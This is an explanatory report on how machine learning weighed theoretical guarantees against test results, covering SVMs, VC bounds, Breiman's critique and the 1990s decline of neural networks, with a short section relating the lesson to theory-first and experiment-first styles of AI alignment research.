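# Theoretical rigor versus empirical results in choosing research paradigms: the lesson of neural networks and its use in AI alignment

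## Proofs, explanations and test results as grounds for choosing a method

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programmers fit a program to examples instead of writing out its rules. Researchers choose between methods based partly on what mathematicians can prove about them and partly on how well they perform in tests, and these two grounds have often favored different methods. The best-known case is the neural network. In the 1990s neural networks performed well on some tasks, such as reading handwriting, but nobody could prove that training one would succeed. Around 2000 many researchers turned to methods that came with proofs, chiefly the support vector machine (SVM). Neural networks came back in the early 2010s because of their results, and nearly all of today's leading AI systems are neural networks. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*,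 a post of December 2017, Yann LeCun argued that a wrong attitude to theory had led the field to abandon neural networks for more than ten years "despite ample empirical evidence" that they worked. LeCun built neural networks himself and was a party to the dispute, so his account needs checking against the record. People now also cite the episode in a dispute over how to do research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.

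### The terms, on one example

Suppose a post office wants a program that reads handwritten digits. A scanner turns each digit into a 28-by-28 grid of grey pixels, stored as 784 numbers, and the program must use those numbers to assign a label from 0 to 9. The office has 70,000 correctly labelled images. It sets aside 10,000 for testing and builds the program with the other 60,000.

A neural network is a chain of simple arithmetical steps with adjustable numbers in it. In a small one, each of 100 "hidden units" takes a weighted sum of the 784 pixel values, adds a constant, and replaces the result by zero if it is negative. Ten output units, one per digit, then take weighted sums of those 100 results, and the highest score decides the label. For an image x:

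scores(x) = V · max(0, Wx + b) + c

The tables W and V and the lists b and c hold the 79,510 adjustable numbers, usually called weights. The weights start out random, so the first answers are random too.

Training changes the network's weights to reduce the loss L, a single number that measures how wrong the network is, on average, over the training images. For each weight, the gradient ∇L(w) gives how steeply the loss would rise if that weight increased. Gradient descent repeats one update many thousands of times, moving every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss: w ← w − η∇L(w), where η is a small step size.

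The difficulty is where the procedure stops. If the loss is a landscape and the weights are a position in it, gradient descent is a walker who only goes downhill, and such a walker can end in a hollow that lies well above the deepest valley. The hollow is a local minimum; the deepest point is the global one. Some landscapes have no such traps. A loss is convex if, for any two settings of the weights u and v and any t between 0 and 1,

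L(tu + (1−t)v) ≤ tL(u) + (1−t)L(v),

so that the surface never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points. Suppose u were a hollow and v lay lower. The line from u to v would slope down from the start, the surface would lie on or under it, and there would be lower ground right next to u, which contradicts its being a hollow. Every local minimum of a convex loss is therefore a global one, and a suitable descent method provably gets as close to the lowest loss as anyone likes.

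The loss of a neural network is not convex. Swapping two hidden units in a well-trained network, along with all their weights, leaves its outputs and therefore its loss unchanged. If the loss were convex, the setting halfway between the original and the swapped one would do at least as well. But at that point the two units are identical, so the network has in effect lost a unit and will usually do worse. This kind of non-convexity is harmless because the two swapped settings are equally good. The worry was about other local minima with high loss, which no theorem of the time ruled out.

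An SVM has no bad hollows. In its basic form it separates two classes, say threes from all other digits, with one weighted sum w·x + b that should come out positive for threes and negative for the rest. Among the boundaries that do this it takes the one with the widest margin, the empty strip between the boundary and the nearest examples, whose width is 2/‖w‖. Training minimizes

½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)),

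where yᵢ is +1 for a three and −1 for anything else. The first term favours a wide strip, the second adds a penalty for each image inside the strip or on the wrong side of it, and C sets the exchange rate between them. Both terms are convex, so their sum is convex. Ten such classifiers cover the ten digits.

A single weighted sum of pixels, though, can't use facts such as "this pixel and that one are both dark". Products of two pixels can capture such facts, but there are 307,720 distinct products. A kernel is a function that compares two images as if it had computed all those products, without computing them individually. The kernel (x·x′)² multiplies the two images pixel by pixel, adds up the 784 results and squares the total. The SVM then scores a new image by its similarity to certain stored training images, which is presumably what LeCun meant by "glorified template matching". Training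 remains convex because it adjusts only the weights in the final sum. Rahimi and Recht (2008), in *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks*, applied the same restriction to a neural network. They fixed the hidden units at random and fitted only the weighted sum that follows them, which let them prove a limit on the error.

A low loss on the training images matters only as a means to classifying new images correctly. A program that stored all 60,000 training images and looked each one up would make no mistakes on them but could not classify any other image. Overfitting is the milder form of this failure, in which a program fits accidents of its examples that new cases do not share. Generalization is good performance on cases not seen in training. With 79,510 weights and 60,000 training images, the network seemed likely to overfit. The office checks by measuring its error on the 10,000 held-out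 images in the drawer, called the test set. This empirical result requires no theory of how the program works. It applies to digits like those in the drawer, so it may not hold in a town where people put a bar through their sevens. It also becomes less reliable if the engineers repeatedly use the test set to choose between designs.

### What "rigor" can mean

LeCun was replying to a speech Ali Rahimi gave at NIPS, the field's main conference, when he and Ben Recht received a prize for an older paper. In it, Rahimi called machine learning "alchemy". Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) explains the word as a growing stock of tricks that work well but that people understand poorly, and compares it to cryptography before Claude Shannon and before Diffie and Hellman. LeCun took the speech as a call to go back to methods with theorems. He wrote that this is like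 searching for lost keys under the street light while knowing they fell elsewhere. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi denied asking for this. He wrote that "Math for math's sake won't help" and that he wanted "simple experiments and simple theorems" that would let people communicate their insights. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), he and Recht used "rigor" to mean a quality of an investigation that experiments can have as well as proofs.

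Part of the quarrel comes from the word, which covers at least three things.

A guarantee is a proved statement about what a method will do, given stated assumptions. If the labels of the 60,000 training images are shuffled so that each image carries a random digit, the SVM's training will still provably reach the lowest loss, but the resulting classifier will be worthless on new digits. The theorem proves only that training finds the minimum of the loss, regardless of why that loss was chosen. Whether the minimum is useful is a separate question, which learning theorists approached with bounds on the error.

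An explanation is an account of why a method works that also predicts when it will fail. For example, a simple digit classifier averages the training images of each digit and gives a new image the label of the closest average. This works tolerably well on centred digits because most people put ink in roughly the same places when they write a given digit. If that is the reason, shifting an image a few pixels sideways should ruin the result, because the ink will no longer line up with the average. An engineer could check this in an afternoon, without proving a theorem or deriving the method from theory.

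Some derivations inspire a method without explaining why it works. Probability theory gives the best possible guess at a handwritten digit if one knows how likely each pattern of ink is for each digit, but nobody knows this for patterns of 784 pixels. A method called naive Bayes therefore assumes that the pixels vary independently within each digit, which leaves only 784 separate probabilities to multiply. The assumption is false, because pens draw continuous strokes and dark pixels tend to have dark neighbours. The classifier still labels most digits correctly, but the derivation cannot explain this success because it relies on the false assumption.

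Neural networks began with a looser inspiration. 37steps, a website on pattern recognition, recounts how Frank Rosenblatt, who published a book on the subject in 1962, modelled his "perceptron" on layers of nerve cells. The likeness to a brain proved nothing about the perceptron and didn't help predict which images it would get wrong. Around 1970 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a simple perceptron cannot tell whether a picture shows one connected blob or several. The proof was correct, but it applied only to perceptrons with a single trainable layer. Networks with several layers did not have this limitation, but they were hard to train and prone to overfitting. Other classifiers were easier to train, so engineers also had practical reasons to avoid networks. Still, people came to treat the theorem as a judgment on all neural networks. According to 37steps, the field of pattern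 recognition avoided them for almost 25 years, and people who presented work on them were asked whether they had read Minsky and Papert.

Good results can also come without any guarantee, explanation or derivation. LeCun argues that this is usual in engineering, where the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. His examples include only inventions that succeeded, not the ones that nobody understood and that never worked.

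### Accepting a method and pursuing it

How much a missing proof should count depends on the decision at hand. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished two stances that scientists take toward a theory, an account that Fischer (2026) builds on in *Scientific Promise*. To accept a theory is to pick it from among its rivals and treat it "as if it were true". To pursue a theory is to work on it, and scientists often pursue theories that Laudan calls "patently less acceptable, less worthy of belief, than their rivals". They have to, because a new theory has had no time to gather support and would never gain any if everyone worked only on well-supported theories. Laudan also applied the distinction to whole research traditions, which are families of theories that share assumptions about what exists and how to study it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's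 *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality* traces that unit back to Thomas Kuhn's "paradigm". A research paradigm in machine learning is a similar unit, a set of methods, problems and standards that a community works by.

Laudan held that scientists should accept a theory based on its total success in solving problems, but that it is always rational to pursue the tradition that is progressing fastest. *Scientific Rationality and Progress* (Moser, 1991) gives his measure of total success as the number and importance of the empirical problems a theory solves, minus the number and importance of those that only a rival has solved and of the theory's own conceptual difficulties. Laudan's example of pursuit was John Dalton's atomic theory. It had serious problems, and the established theory of chemical affinities had a century of support, but Dalton's theory predicted that substances combine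 in fixed ratios, which gave chemists a great deal to measure. Many chemists pursued it without accepting it. *Theory Pursuit* (Whitt, 1990) reports that the chemist Edward Frankland would not "accept it as true" but went on using it "as a useful ladder". Judgements about which theories to pursue can be wrong. In the 1880s Jacobus van 't Hoff decided that the kinetic-molecular theory, now a standard part of physics courses, was not worth pursuing, comparing it to an investment that yielded barely 4 percent interest.

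Fischer lists the weak points of the rate test. A new idea has no rate yet, a past rate may not continue, and the verdict changes with the stretch of years one looks at. The most serious weakness for neural networks is that the rate depends on how many people are at work, so a line of research that everybody has left will show no progress, whatever its merits. Moser raises a deeper objection. Laudan defines rationality by progress in solving problems, but deciding what counts as an adequate solution already takes a standard of rationality. In machine learning, the choice of standard decides which method is judged better. The networks of the 1990s had solved something if a solution is a low error on held-out digits, but not if it must include a proof that training converges.

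The standards for pursuing an idea are looser than those for accepting it in some ways and stricter in others. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, agree that pursuit can rest on thinner evidence and on analogies that would be suspect as grounds for acceptance. Rosenblatt's analogy with brain cells, for example, may have been a fair reason to study perceptrons, though it was never a reason to trust them. But they argue that pursuit also requires an idea to offer something to gain. They treat the choice as an investment, weighing the value of a possible result and the chance of getting it against the resources needed. A thoroughly established theory can therefore be a poor choice to pursue, because there is little left to find.

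*Scientific Method*, a textbook chapter from eCampusOntario, adds a third stance toward a theory, which is to use it. Engineers build bridges with classical physics because its equations are simpler and good enough, though physicists no longer accept it as the best description of the world.

The post office needs a method to use now. Suppose, with invented figures, that the SVM misreads 1.4 percent of held-out digits, about the same as five years ago, and that the network misreads 2 percent, down from 5. The office should buy the SVM, because it makes fewer mistakes and its training reaches the same minimum on every run. A student choosing what to work on for ten years can look at the same figures and sensibly pick the network, because its error is falling, much about it is unexplained, and few others may be working on it. The network's lack of a training guarantee is a drawback for the office,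 but it gives the student a problem to work on. Not every student should choose the network, though. The fall from 5 to 2 may have used up the easy gains, and a student who is good at proofs and has no fast computer might do better elsewhere. A research community also doesn't have to settle on one method. Laudan allowed that a single scientist may work in two incompatible traditions at once, and a field can do so far more easily. LeCun's complaint is therefore strongest when applied to what researchers chose to work on. It was reasonable for many people to use SVMs in 2000, but it may have been a serious mistake that so few went on working on networks, if that is what happened.

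### The two styles of alignment research

Alignment researchers want AI systems to do what their makers and users intend, even as the systems become more capable than the people who check their work. Some start from theory, looking for definitions, theorems or principles of safe AI before or independently of experiments on current models. For example, they ask what it would mean for a system to accept correction and whether any design can guarantee it. Others start by training, testing and modifying existing models to find and remove unwanted behaviour.

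The neural-network episode seems to favour the experimenters, because researchers who held out for proofs missed what the test results showed. The theorists can reply that test results cover only cases like those tested, and that they are worried about systems nobody has built yet. Both sides also need to specify which decision they mean. A company that must decide this month whether to release a model has to rely, like the post office, on the guarantees, explanations and test results that exist now. A researcher choosing a programme for the next ten years, like the student, can reasonably bet on a theory that has so far produced nothing the company could use.

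## What learning theory guaranteed in the 1990s, and what it left open

With SVMs, convexity removed the post office's worry about training but not about overfitting. To address overfitting, advocates of SVMs relied on a theory of generalization that Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis began in the Soviet Union around 1970. Vapnik later helped invent the SVM at Bell Laboratories. His colleague Burges (1998) explained the theory to newcomers in *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition* and acknowledged how much the theory left unproven.

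### Vapnik's bound, term by term

Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether an image shows a three. Assume that the training images and all future images come independently from one fixed source, whatever that source is like. Then, with probability at least 1 − η,

true error ≤ training error + √( [h(ln(2n/h) + 1) − ln(η/4)] / n )

The true error is the classifier's error rate over everything the source could produce, n is the number of training images, and h is the VC dimension of the class of classifiers from which training picks one. η is the risk, chosen in advance, of drawing a training set for which the inequality fails.

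A class of classifiers shatters a set of points if, for every possible labelling of those points, one of its classifiers gets every label right. The VC dimension, h, is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter. Straight lines in a plane can shatter the three corners of a triangle but no set of four points, so h = 3. For a weighted sum of 784 pixels plus a constant, h = 785. The VC dimension often grows with the number of adjustable parameters, but a class with few parameters can still have a large VC dimension. Burges repeats an example from Levin and Denker, who labelled points on a line by the sign of sin(αx). This class has one parameter, α, and an infinite VC dimension, because a suitable α makes the wave oscillate fast enough to fit any labels on any number of well-chosen points.

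The square root comes from ordinary statistics. If we choose a classifier before seeing any data, its error on n images will differ from its true error by roughly 1/√n, like the sampling error in a poll. This may not hold after training, because training picks the classifier with the lowest error on the data, and in a large class some classifiers will do well by luck. We therefore need to limit the gap between the two errors for every classifier in the class at once, a property called uniform convergence. The proof compares the training set with an imaginary second set of the same size. A class of VC dimension h can label those 2n points in at most (2en/h)^h different ways, and the logarithm of that number is h(ln(2n/h) + 1), the main term in the formula.

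With the post office's figures, n = 60,000 and η = 0.05, the part with η is 4.38, which is negligible. For h = 500 the main term is 500 × (ln 240 + 1), about 3,240. Dividing by n gives 0.054, and the square root is 0.23. With 95 percent confidence, a classifier from this class that makes no training errors will be wrong on at most 23 percent of new images. This is a weak guarantee, since a program that always answers "not a three" is wrong on only about 10 percent. For h = 60,000 the square root is 1.30, which makes the bound vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 100 percent. The added term passes 1 when h reaches about 0.37 of n, or roughly 22,000 here.

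Measured errors were much smaller than the bound. On MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, which has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images like the post office example, an SVM with a Gaussian kernel gets 1.40 percent of the test images wrong. Under this kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), two images are less similar the further apart they are, and σ sets how fast the similarity falls. Burges proves that the VC dimension of such SVMs is infinite if the penalty C may take any value, so the bound does not apply to them. A less flexible class would not have closed the gap, because even for a VC dimension of h = 1 the added term is 0.017, or 1.7 percent, which is more than the SVM's entire measured error on all ten digits.

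The test set also gives a guarantee, one much tighter than the VC bound. The engineers fixed the SVM before they used the test images, so they did not use those images to choose among classifiers, and the statistics used for polls apply directly. An error of 1.40 percent on 10,000 images puts the true error between about 1.2 and 1.6 percent with 95 percent confidence, again assuming that all images come from one source. The VC bound could add a limit that requires no held-out images and an account of which classes of classifiers generalize.

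A vacuous bound is also no evidence that a method will fail. Burges's example is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new image the label of the most similar training image. It makes no errors on its training set, whatever the labels, so its VC dimension is infinite, yet it can still perform well. The small network's 79,510 weights make its bound vacuous too, and it can also still perform well. Eric Baum and David Haussler showed in 1989 that for networks with one hidden layer and W weights, some sources of data require on the order of W/ε examples to bring the error down to ε. For a 10 percent error, that suggests about 800,000 images, more than ten times what the post office has. But the result is about the worst sources of data, and nobody had shown that handwriting was one of them.

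### What the margin was meant to repair

SVMs with kernels looked even worse than networks by this measure. The kernel (x·x′)² on 784 pixels gives h = 307,721. For a fourth-degree kernel on images of 16 by 16 pixels, Burges computes a space of 183,181,376 dimensions. Anyone following the usual advice would have rejected such a classifier without trying it. SVMs worked anyway, which Vapnik attributed to the margin, the width of the empty strip between the classes.

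The second theorem in the argument assumes that all the points lie in a ball of diameter D and that the class contains only separating planes with a margin of at least M. Under these assumptions, h is at most D²/M², rounded up, plus one, regardless of the number of dimensions. If D is 20 times M, h is at most 401, even in a space of 307,720 dimensions. The bound then adds about 0.21, which is still a lot, but it is no longer vacuous. Maximizing the margin limits the flexibility of the class without discarding any pixels or products of pixels.

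Burges points out that this theorem does not quite apply to SVMs. It covers what he calls gap tolerant classifiers, which count any point inside the strip or outside the ball as correct, whereas an SVM has to label those points. The bound also requires the researcher to fix the classes before looking at the data, but an SVM's margin depends on the training images. Burges reports that the original argument was known to be flawed for this reason. John Shawe-Taylor and colleagues had proved bounds for classes that depend on the data, but those bounds were much looser than the ones above. Burges concludes that no existing theory guaranteed that a given family of SVMs would be accurate on a given problem, and he calls the arguments for the margin "plausibility arguments".

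Burges also tried the theory out. He trained Gaussian-kernel SVMs with many different widths σ on 10,000 digit images, tested them on 60,000 others, and compared the bound (with D²/M² in place of h) with the measured error. In the case he plotted, the bound was about 100 times too high, but it was lowest at the same width as the measured error. For the digits 2 to 9, the σ² that minimized the bound was within a factor of two of the σ² that minimized the error. The result for the digit 1 was inconclusive. So a researcher could have used the bound to choose the width, though not to predict the error. A second bound of Vapnik's, the number of support vectors (the training images that fix the boundary) divided by the number of training images, was tighter, but it had no minimum in the range Burges tried, so it didn't help choose the width.

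Other introductions could easily give readers a more confident picture. Campbell, in *An Introduction to Kernel Methods*, called the approach "systematic and principled" and wrote that learning theory or Bayesian arguments could readily justify its good generalization. Burges would have accepted this if "justify" meant that theory gave a sensible reason to expect good results, but theorists had not proved those results.

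### What convexity does and does not buy

SVM training always reaches the lowest loss, so when the result is poor, the fault must lie with the kernel, the penalty C or the images. When a neural network does badly, an engineer cannot tell whether the network was unsuitable or gradient descent got stuck.

But the guarantee holds only within the class that the engineer chose. Suppose she sets σ so small that every image counts as similar only to itself. In Burges's exact solution for this case, the SVM classifies the whole training set correctly and gives any image far from all the training images the score (N₊ − N₋)/(N₊ + N₋), where N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of training images of each kind. With 6,000 threes and 54,000 other digits, the score is −0.8. The program therefore answers "not a three" for every new image, even though training has reached the proven global minimum of its objective.

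Convexity gives SVMs a better training guarantee than neural networks have, but it doesn't help with choosing the class of functions, which Burges considered perhaps the biggest limitation of SVMs. An SVM has few settings to tune once the kernel is fixed, he wrote, but the kernel is "a very big rug under which to sweep parameters". If somebody scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way, a large class of SVMs would give exactly the same results as before, while the best neural networks would be severely handicapped. The designers of those networks had built in the fact that neighbouring pixels belong together, which standard SVMs did not use.

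### Theorems about neural networks

In 1989 George Cybenko proved that a network with one hidden layer of smooth on-off units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired, provided it has enough hidden units. Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved a similar result the same year for a broader family of units. The reason is simplest to see for a function of one input. Subtracting one unit from another that switches on at a slightly different place makes a bump, and enough bumps of the right heights can trace any curve. A big enough lookup table can also approximate any continuous function. The proofs answered the complaint, left over from Minsky and Papert, that networks could not represent interesting functions. They did not establish how many units a given task needs, whether training would find the right weights, or how well the trained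 network would do on new cases.

Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest studied how hard it is to train a network with any number of inputs but only three units, two hidden and one output, each of which answers yes or no. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights make this network label a given training set perfectly. No known method for solving NP-complete problems stays fast as the problem grows, and most computer scientists believe none exists. So nobody should expect an efficient procedure that trains even this tiny network correctly every time. But the theorem is about getting perfect answers on the hardest training sets, while the post office has one particular training set and can tolerate a few mistakes. Blum and Rivest also described a network that is hard to train but becomes easier to train with a richer representation. Practitioners in the 1990s mostly reported that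 bad local minima were rare, and no theorem supported or contradicted this.

Peter Bartlett's work, published between 1996 and 1998, came closest to explaining how a network with more weights than examples could generalize. He considered networks with one hidden layer in which the absolute values of the weights into each unit sum to at most A. Ignoring constants and some logarithms, he showed that the true error is at most an error estimate from the training set plus A³√((ln d)/n), where d is the number of inputs and n the number of training examples. This bound does not depend on the number of hidden units, so a very large network with small weights may generalize better than a small one with huge weights. Bartlett noted that the result supported two tricks engineers already used, shrinking the weights a little at every step and stopping training early.

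As a guarantee, the formula was hardly better than Vapnik's. With 784 inputs and 60,000 images, the added term is about 0.01 × A³, which is 0.08 for A = 2 but above 1, and so uninformative, for A = 5. A unit whose 784 weights average 0.05 in size has A = 39. Bartlett contributed the idea that researchers had been counting the wrong thing, which is similar to the idea behind the margin. By 1998, then, learning theory no longer gave a clear reason to expect SVMs to generalize better, though they kept their advantage in training. Both methods had an argument for why a huge class of functions might be harmless, but neither argument gave useful numbers.

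In 1991 MacKay gave a Bayesian alternative in *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*. He treated the weights as unknown quantities with a probability distribution, which let him put error bars on a network's output and compare networks of different designs. He could also calculate the effective number of parameters, which is roughly the number of weights that the data determine rather than leave near their prior values. A network with 79,510 weights could have far fewer effective parameters. Unlike Vapnik's bound, these results depend on prior assumptions about the weights.

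### Breiman's dissent

The statistician Leo Breiman objected to the growing emphasis on mathematical theory that he saw while refereeing for NIPS. He had spent seven years as an academic probabilist and thirteen as a freelance consultant before joining the statistics department at Berkeley. In *Reflections After Refereeing Papers for NIPS*, Breiman (1995) wrote that the field needed "far fewer theorems" and more scientific inquiry and engineering. He listed several largely unanswered questions about neural networks, including why networks with very many parameters don't overfit, what their effective number of parameters is, why training doesn't end in poor local minima, and when to stop training.

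All of these start from something practitioners had seen and theorists had not explained. Breiman wanted explanations in the sense of this report, and he expected experiments to supply many of them. He also didn't favor neural networks over other methods. He mentions a network at the Mayo Clinic that had reached 95 percent accuracy on X-ray-like image data of healthy and diseased bones. A crude run of his own decision trees reached 96 percent, and he suspected that any reasonable method would do about as well.

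Breiman (2001) made a broader criticism in *Statistical Modeling*, which divided data analysts into two cultures. The first, which he put at 98 percent of statisticians, assumes that the data came from a particular random process, such as a straight-line relation plus noise, and proves results about it. The second treats the process as unknown and judges an algorithm by its accuracy on held-out cases. He objected that the first culture's conclusions are "about the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism", and that the usual checks rarely reveal a poor model. In one simulation with seven variables, the standard tests did not reject a straight-line model until the true relation was extremely curved.

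Breiman's medical example uses the records of 155 hepatitis patients, each described by 19 variables. Predicting that every patient survives gives an error of 20.6 percent. Logistic regression, the standard statistical model, reduced this to 17.4 percent, and its coefficients indicated that variables 7 and 11 were important. With those two alone, the error rose to 22.9 percent, worse than predicting survival for everyone. His random forest, a vote among many randomized decision trees, had an error of 12.3 percent and identified variables 12 and 17 as important instead. Either of these alone gave 14.3 percent. A doctor who trusted logistic regression because its theory was better understood would have looked at the wrong variables.

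In his 2001 paper, Breiman exempted Vapnik's theory from his criticism. He wrote that it had produced "a major advance in machine learning", because its bounds had led to SVMs, which he believed were more accurate than neural networks and were starting to replace them. He headed a section of another paper "My kingdom for some good theory". Vapnik's theory assumes only that cases come independently from one source, so Breiman could accept it while rejecting theorems about invented data-generating processes. He also reported an experiment relevant to the worry about local minima. He trained a small network 100 times from different random starting weights, on simple data with three inputs, and it ended in 32 different minima with about the same test error. This fits the view that local minima are common but harmless, though a small network on simple data is weak evidence about large ones.

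Replying in the same issue, the statistician David Cox accepted, "somewhat against the grain", that a black box may be best for a task like flood forecasting, where future conditions resemble past ones. But he noted that people often want predictions for conditions that the data do not cover, such as how many cancers the United States would avoid if doctors cut their use of X-rays by 10 percent. A test set drawn from past data cannot check such a prediction, and Cox thought it becomes increasingly tentative without some understanding of the process. Breiman agreed with this, but he did not accept that every problem should therefore start from a formal model. Another respondent, Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scoring, added that good performance on a test sample does not guarantee good performance on future samples, because conditions change.

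Bradley Efron wrote that experimentation without theory is "prone to faddish wandering". He argued that new methods always look better than old ones, partly because researchers put more effort into tuning the new ones and can easily pick favourable examples without meaning to. He accepted that the post office is happy with any method that reads addresses correctly, but said that prediction alone is only occasionally enough, and he took Breiman's paper as a call for more theory. Breiman replied that he had gone to his first NIPS conference in 1992 expecting hype about neural networks, and had come away "a believer" after many talks in which they beat anything he had seen on difficult prediction problems.

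Efron's warning about unfair comparisons is the stronger part of his reply, since it applies to every contest between methods, including those that SVMs won. But it is a reason to run comparisons more carefully, and a theorem that overstates the error a hundredfold cannot replace them. Two decades later, in *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution*, Efron (2020) saw no clear winners. He called the prediction algorithms a powerful addition to statistics that still needed a lot of development before scientists could use them routinely. Judea Pearl (2020), who works on causal inference, gave Breiman more credit. He thought researchers could safely leave prediction to an opaque algorithm once they had used a separate causal model to decide what to predict and how to remove bias. This division of work meets part of Cox's objection.

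### Vapnik's case for theory

Vapnik opened *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory* (1995) by disputing a claim he kept hearing at conferences, that complex theories do not work and simple algorithms do. He answered it with an old saying, "Nothing is more practical than a good theory." The theory's loose bounds seem to count against him, while the SVM is the best argument in his favour.

Before the SVM, textbooks told engineers to keep the number of features small. Breiman quotes one from 1972 that said they "must be relatively few in number". Vapnik's theory implied that this advice was wrong, or at least guarded against the wrong thing. Engineers needed to limit the capacity of the function class, and a wide margin could do that in a space of any dimension. On this view it was reasonable to map an image into a space of millions of pixel products and separate the classes there. People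 tried it and got low errors on handwritten digits. The theory had led them to a successful method that the standard advice discouraged, which is more than explaining existing practice. In *Statistical Learning and Kernel Methods*, Schölkopf (2000) taught the learning theory, the SVM and kernels in a single course.

This success does not show that the theory explained why SVMs generalize. Burges had found the proof incomplete, and a derivation can lead to a good method without explaining why the method works, as with naive Bayes. But Vapnik needed only the weaker claim that the theory was a good guide to what to build, and Burges's experiment with the kernel widths also supports that claim.

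Vapnik also had a more philosophical argument. In an interview excerpted in the LessWrong post *Link: Interview with Vladimir Vapnik*, he called the bounds "O.K." and treated improving them as a technical problem, separate from the concept behind them. He said that nobody can avoid uniform convergence arguments, and he had a theorem to support this. If a class has infinite VC dimension, then for any number of examples there is some source of data on which training error and true error stay far apart for some classifier in the class. Anyone who wants a guarantee for every possible source therefore has to limit the class. Neural networks and nearest neighbours could escape this only because the sources that people actually meet, such as handwriting, are much easier to learn from than the worst one. Vapnik's bounds were meant to hold without any knowledge of the source, so his theory could not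 describe what makes these sources easier.

In the same interview he sounded much like Breiman. On a dataset known as "forest", he said, accuracy was 85 to 87 percent with 15,000 examples and 98 percent with 500,000, and he concluded that a good rule for this problem could not be a simple one with few parameters. In such a complex world, he thought, one should give up explainability to gain better prediction. But he did not extend this tolerance to deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. KDnuggets' *Does Deep Learning Come from the Devil?* (2015) reports that at a conference that year he criticized it as brute force and said that ideas come either from God, who is clever, or from the devil, who is not.

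## How neural networks lost their standing and regained it, 1995–2012

In 1995 Larry Jackel, who headed the group at Bell Laboratories where Vladimir Vapnik and LeCun worked, made two bets with Vapnik. Jackel bet that by 2000 somebody would have a theory, with clear conditions and bounds, of why big neural networks did well on large datasets. Vapnik bet against this, and added that he should still win if he found the theory himself. Vapnik then bet that by 2005 nobody would be using big networks of that kind.

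Jackel and Vapnik each lost the bet he had proposed. Jackel had expected theory to catch up with practice, but in 2000 the best available theory was something like Bartlett's bound, which for ordinary weights allows an error above 100 percent. Vapnik had expected people to drop whatever theory could not support, but in 2005 LeCun was still getting better results from a network he had designed in the 1990s. Geoffrey Hinton, who later led the revival of neural networks, thought both men were wrong about the obstacle, which in his view was slow computers and small datasets. Whether he is right affects how much the field lost by turning away from networks.

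### The evidence up to 2000

The networks in the bet learned by backpropagation, which computes the gradient one layer at a time, working back from the output. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, a 1986 paper by Hinton and his colleagues popularized the idea, which others had thought of earlier, and set off a wave of enthusiasm.

LeCun applied backpropagation to images. He told Mitchell on *Machine Learning*, a podcast about the field's history, that when he joined Bell Labs in late 1988, his new colleagues had about 7,000 handwritten zip-code digits, which everybody considered a huge dataset. Within two months his convolutional network beat every earlier result on it. Each unit in the network's first layer looks at only a small patch of the image, and units looking at different patches share the same weights, so if one responds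 to a vertical stroke in the top left corner, another responds to the same stroke in the bottom right. Later layers combine these responses to detect larger shapes. A first-layer unit with a 5-by-5-pixel patch needs 26 adjustable numbers, against 785 for a hidden unit in the post office's plain network.

These networks were also used in commercial products. Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms* reports that in 1996, after field trials, Bell Labs' digit recognizer went into the check-reading machines that NCR made for banks. Apple used a neural network to read hand-printed letters on its Newton MessagePad. The standard AI textbook of 1995 covered neural networks in one of its 27 chapters, which was more space than the textbooks of the 1980s had given them.

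*Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) then compared many methods on one standard set of digits. A plain network with 300 hidden units misread 4.7 percent of the test images, an SVM about 1.1 percent, and the convolutional network 0.95 percent. Given these figures, it was reasonable in 1998 to think poorly of plain networks. The convolutional network did slightly better than the SVM, but specialists had spent years designing it for images. The SVM came close without any knowledge of images, so someone with a different problem, such as sorting loan applications, had good reason to try an SVM first.

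The 4.7 percent error rate for plain networks was misleading. In 2003 Patrice Simard, Dave Steinkraus and John Platt at Microsoft trained a plain network with 800 hidden units and a different loss function, and without any new theorem they cut the error rate to 1.6 percent. The earlier figure reflected how people trained such networks in 1998 as much as what the networks could do, and nobody could have known this from the 1998 comparison alone.

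In 2003 Simard, Steinkraus and Platt wrote that neural networks had been extremely popular in the early 1990s but had since fallen out of favor. They reported that in 2000 the organizers of the NIPS conference had pointed out that having "neural networks" in a submission's title correlated with rejection, while "support vector machines" and "Bayesian networks" correlated with acceptance. Platt had invented a popular way of training support vector machines, so the complaint did not come only from neural-network partisans. But the three gave no figures, and the correlation doesn't show why the papers were rejected. Reviewers may have disliked the topic, or the papers on it may have been worse. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in his notebook *Neural Nets, Connectionism, Perceptrons, etc* (2001), also recalls seeing neural networks virtually disappear from the conference's proceedings. He felt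 "very retro" for including them in a course in 2008, and dropped them the year after.

There is some evidence that the papers were weak. In *A Study of Experimental Evaluations of Neural Network Learning Algorithms*, Prechelt (1994) examined every article in two leading neural-network journals from 1993 and the first months of 1994. Of the 271 articles, 113 mainly proposed or tested a learning algorithm for practical use. For each of these, he counted the problems used and the known algorithms compared. He classified the problems as real (data from actual observations), realistic (data simulated from something like a robot arm), or artificial (data made from a simple formula).

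Readers of these journals could not have found out whether the new algorithms were any good. About a third of the 113 articles used no real or realistic problem, and only 6 percent used more than one real problem. A third made no quantitative comparison with any other algorithm. Twenty used the parity problem, in which the network must determine whether the number of ones in a string is odd. Prechelt set what he called a very modest standard, which required at least two real or realistic problems and a comparison with at least one other algorithm, and 82 percent of the articles failed it. He added that two articles rarely gave directly comparable results on the same problem.

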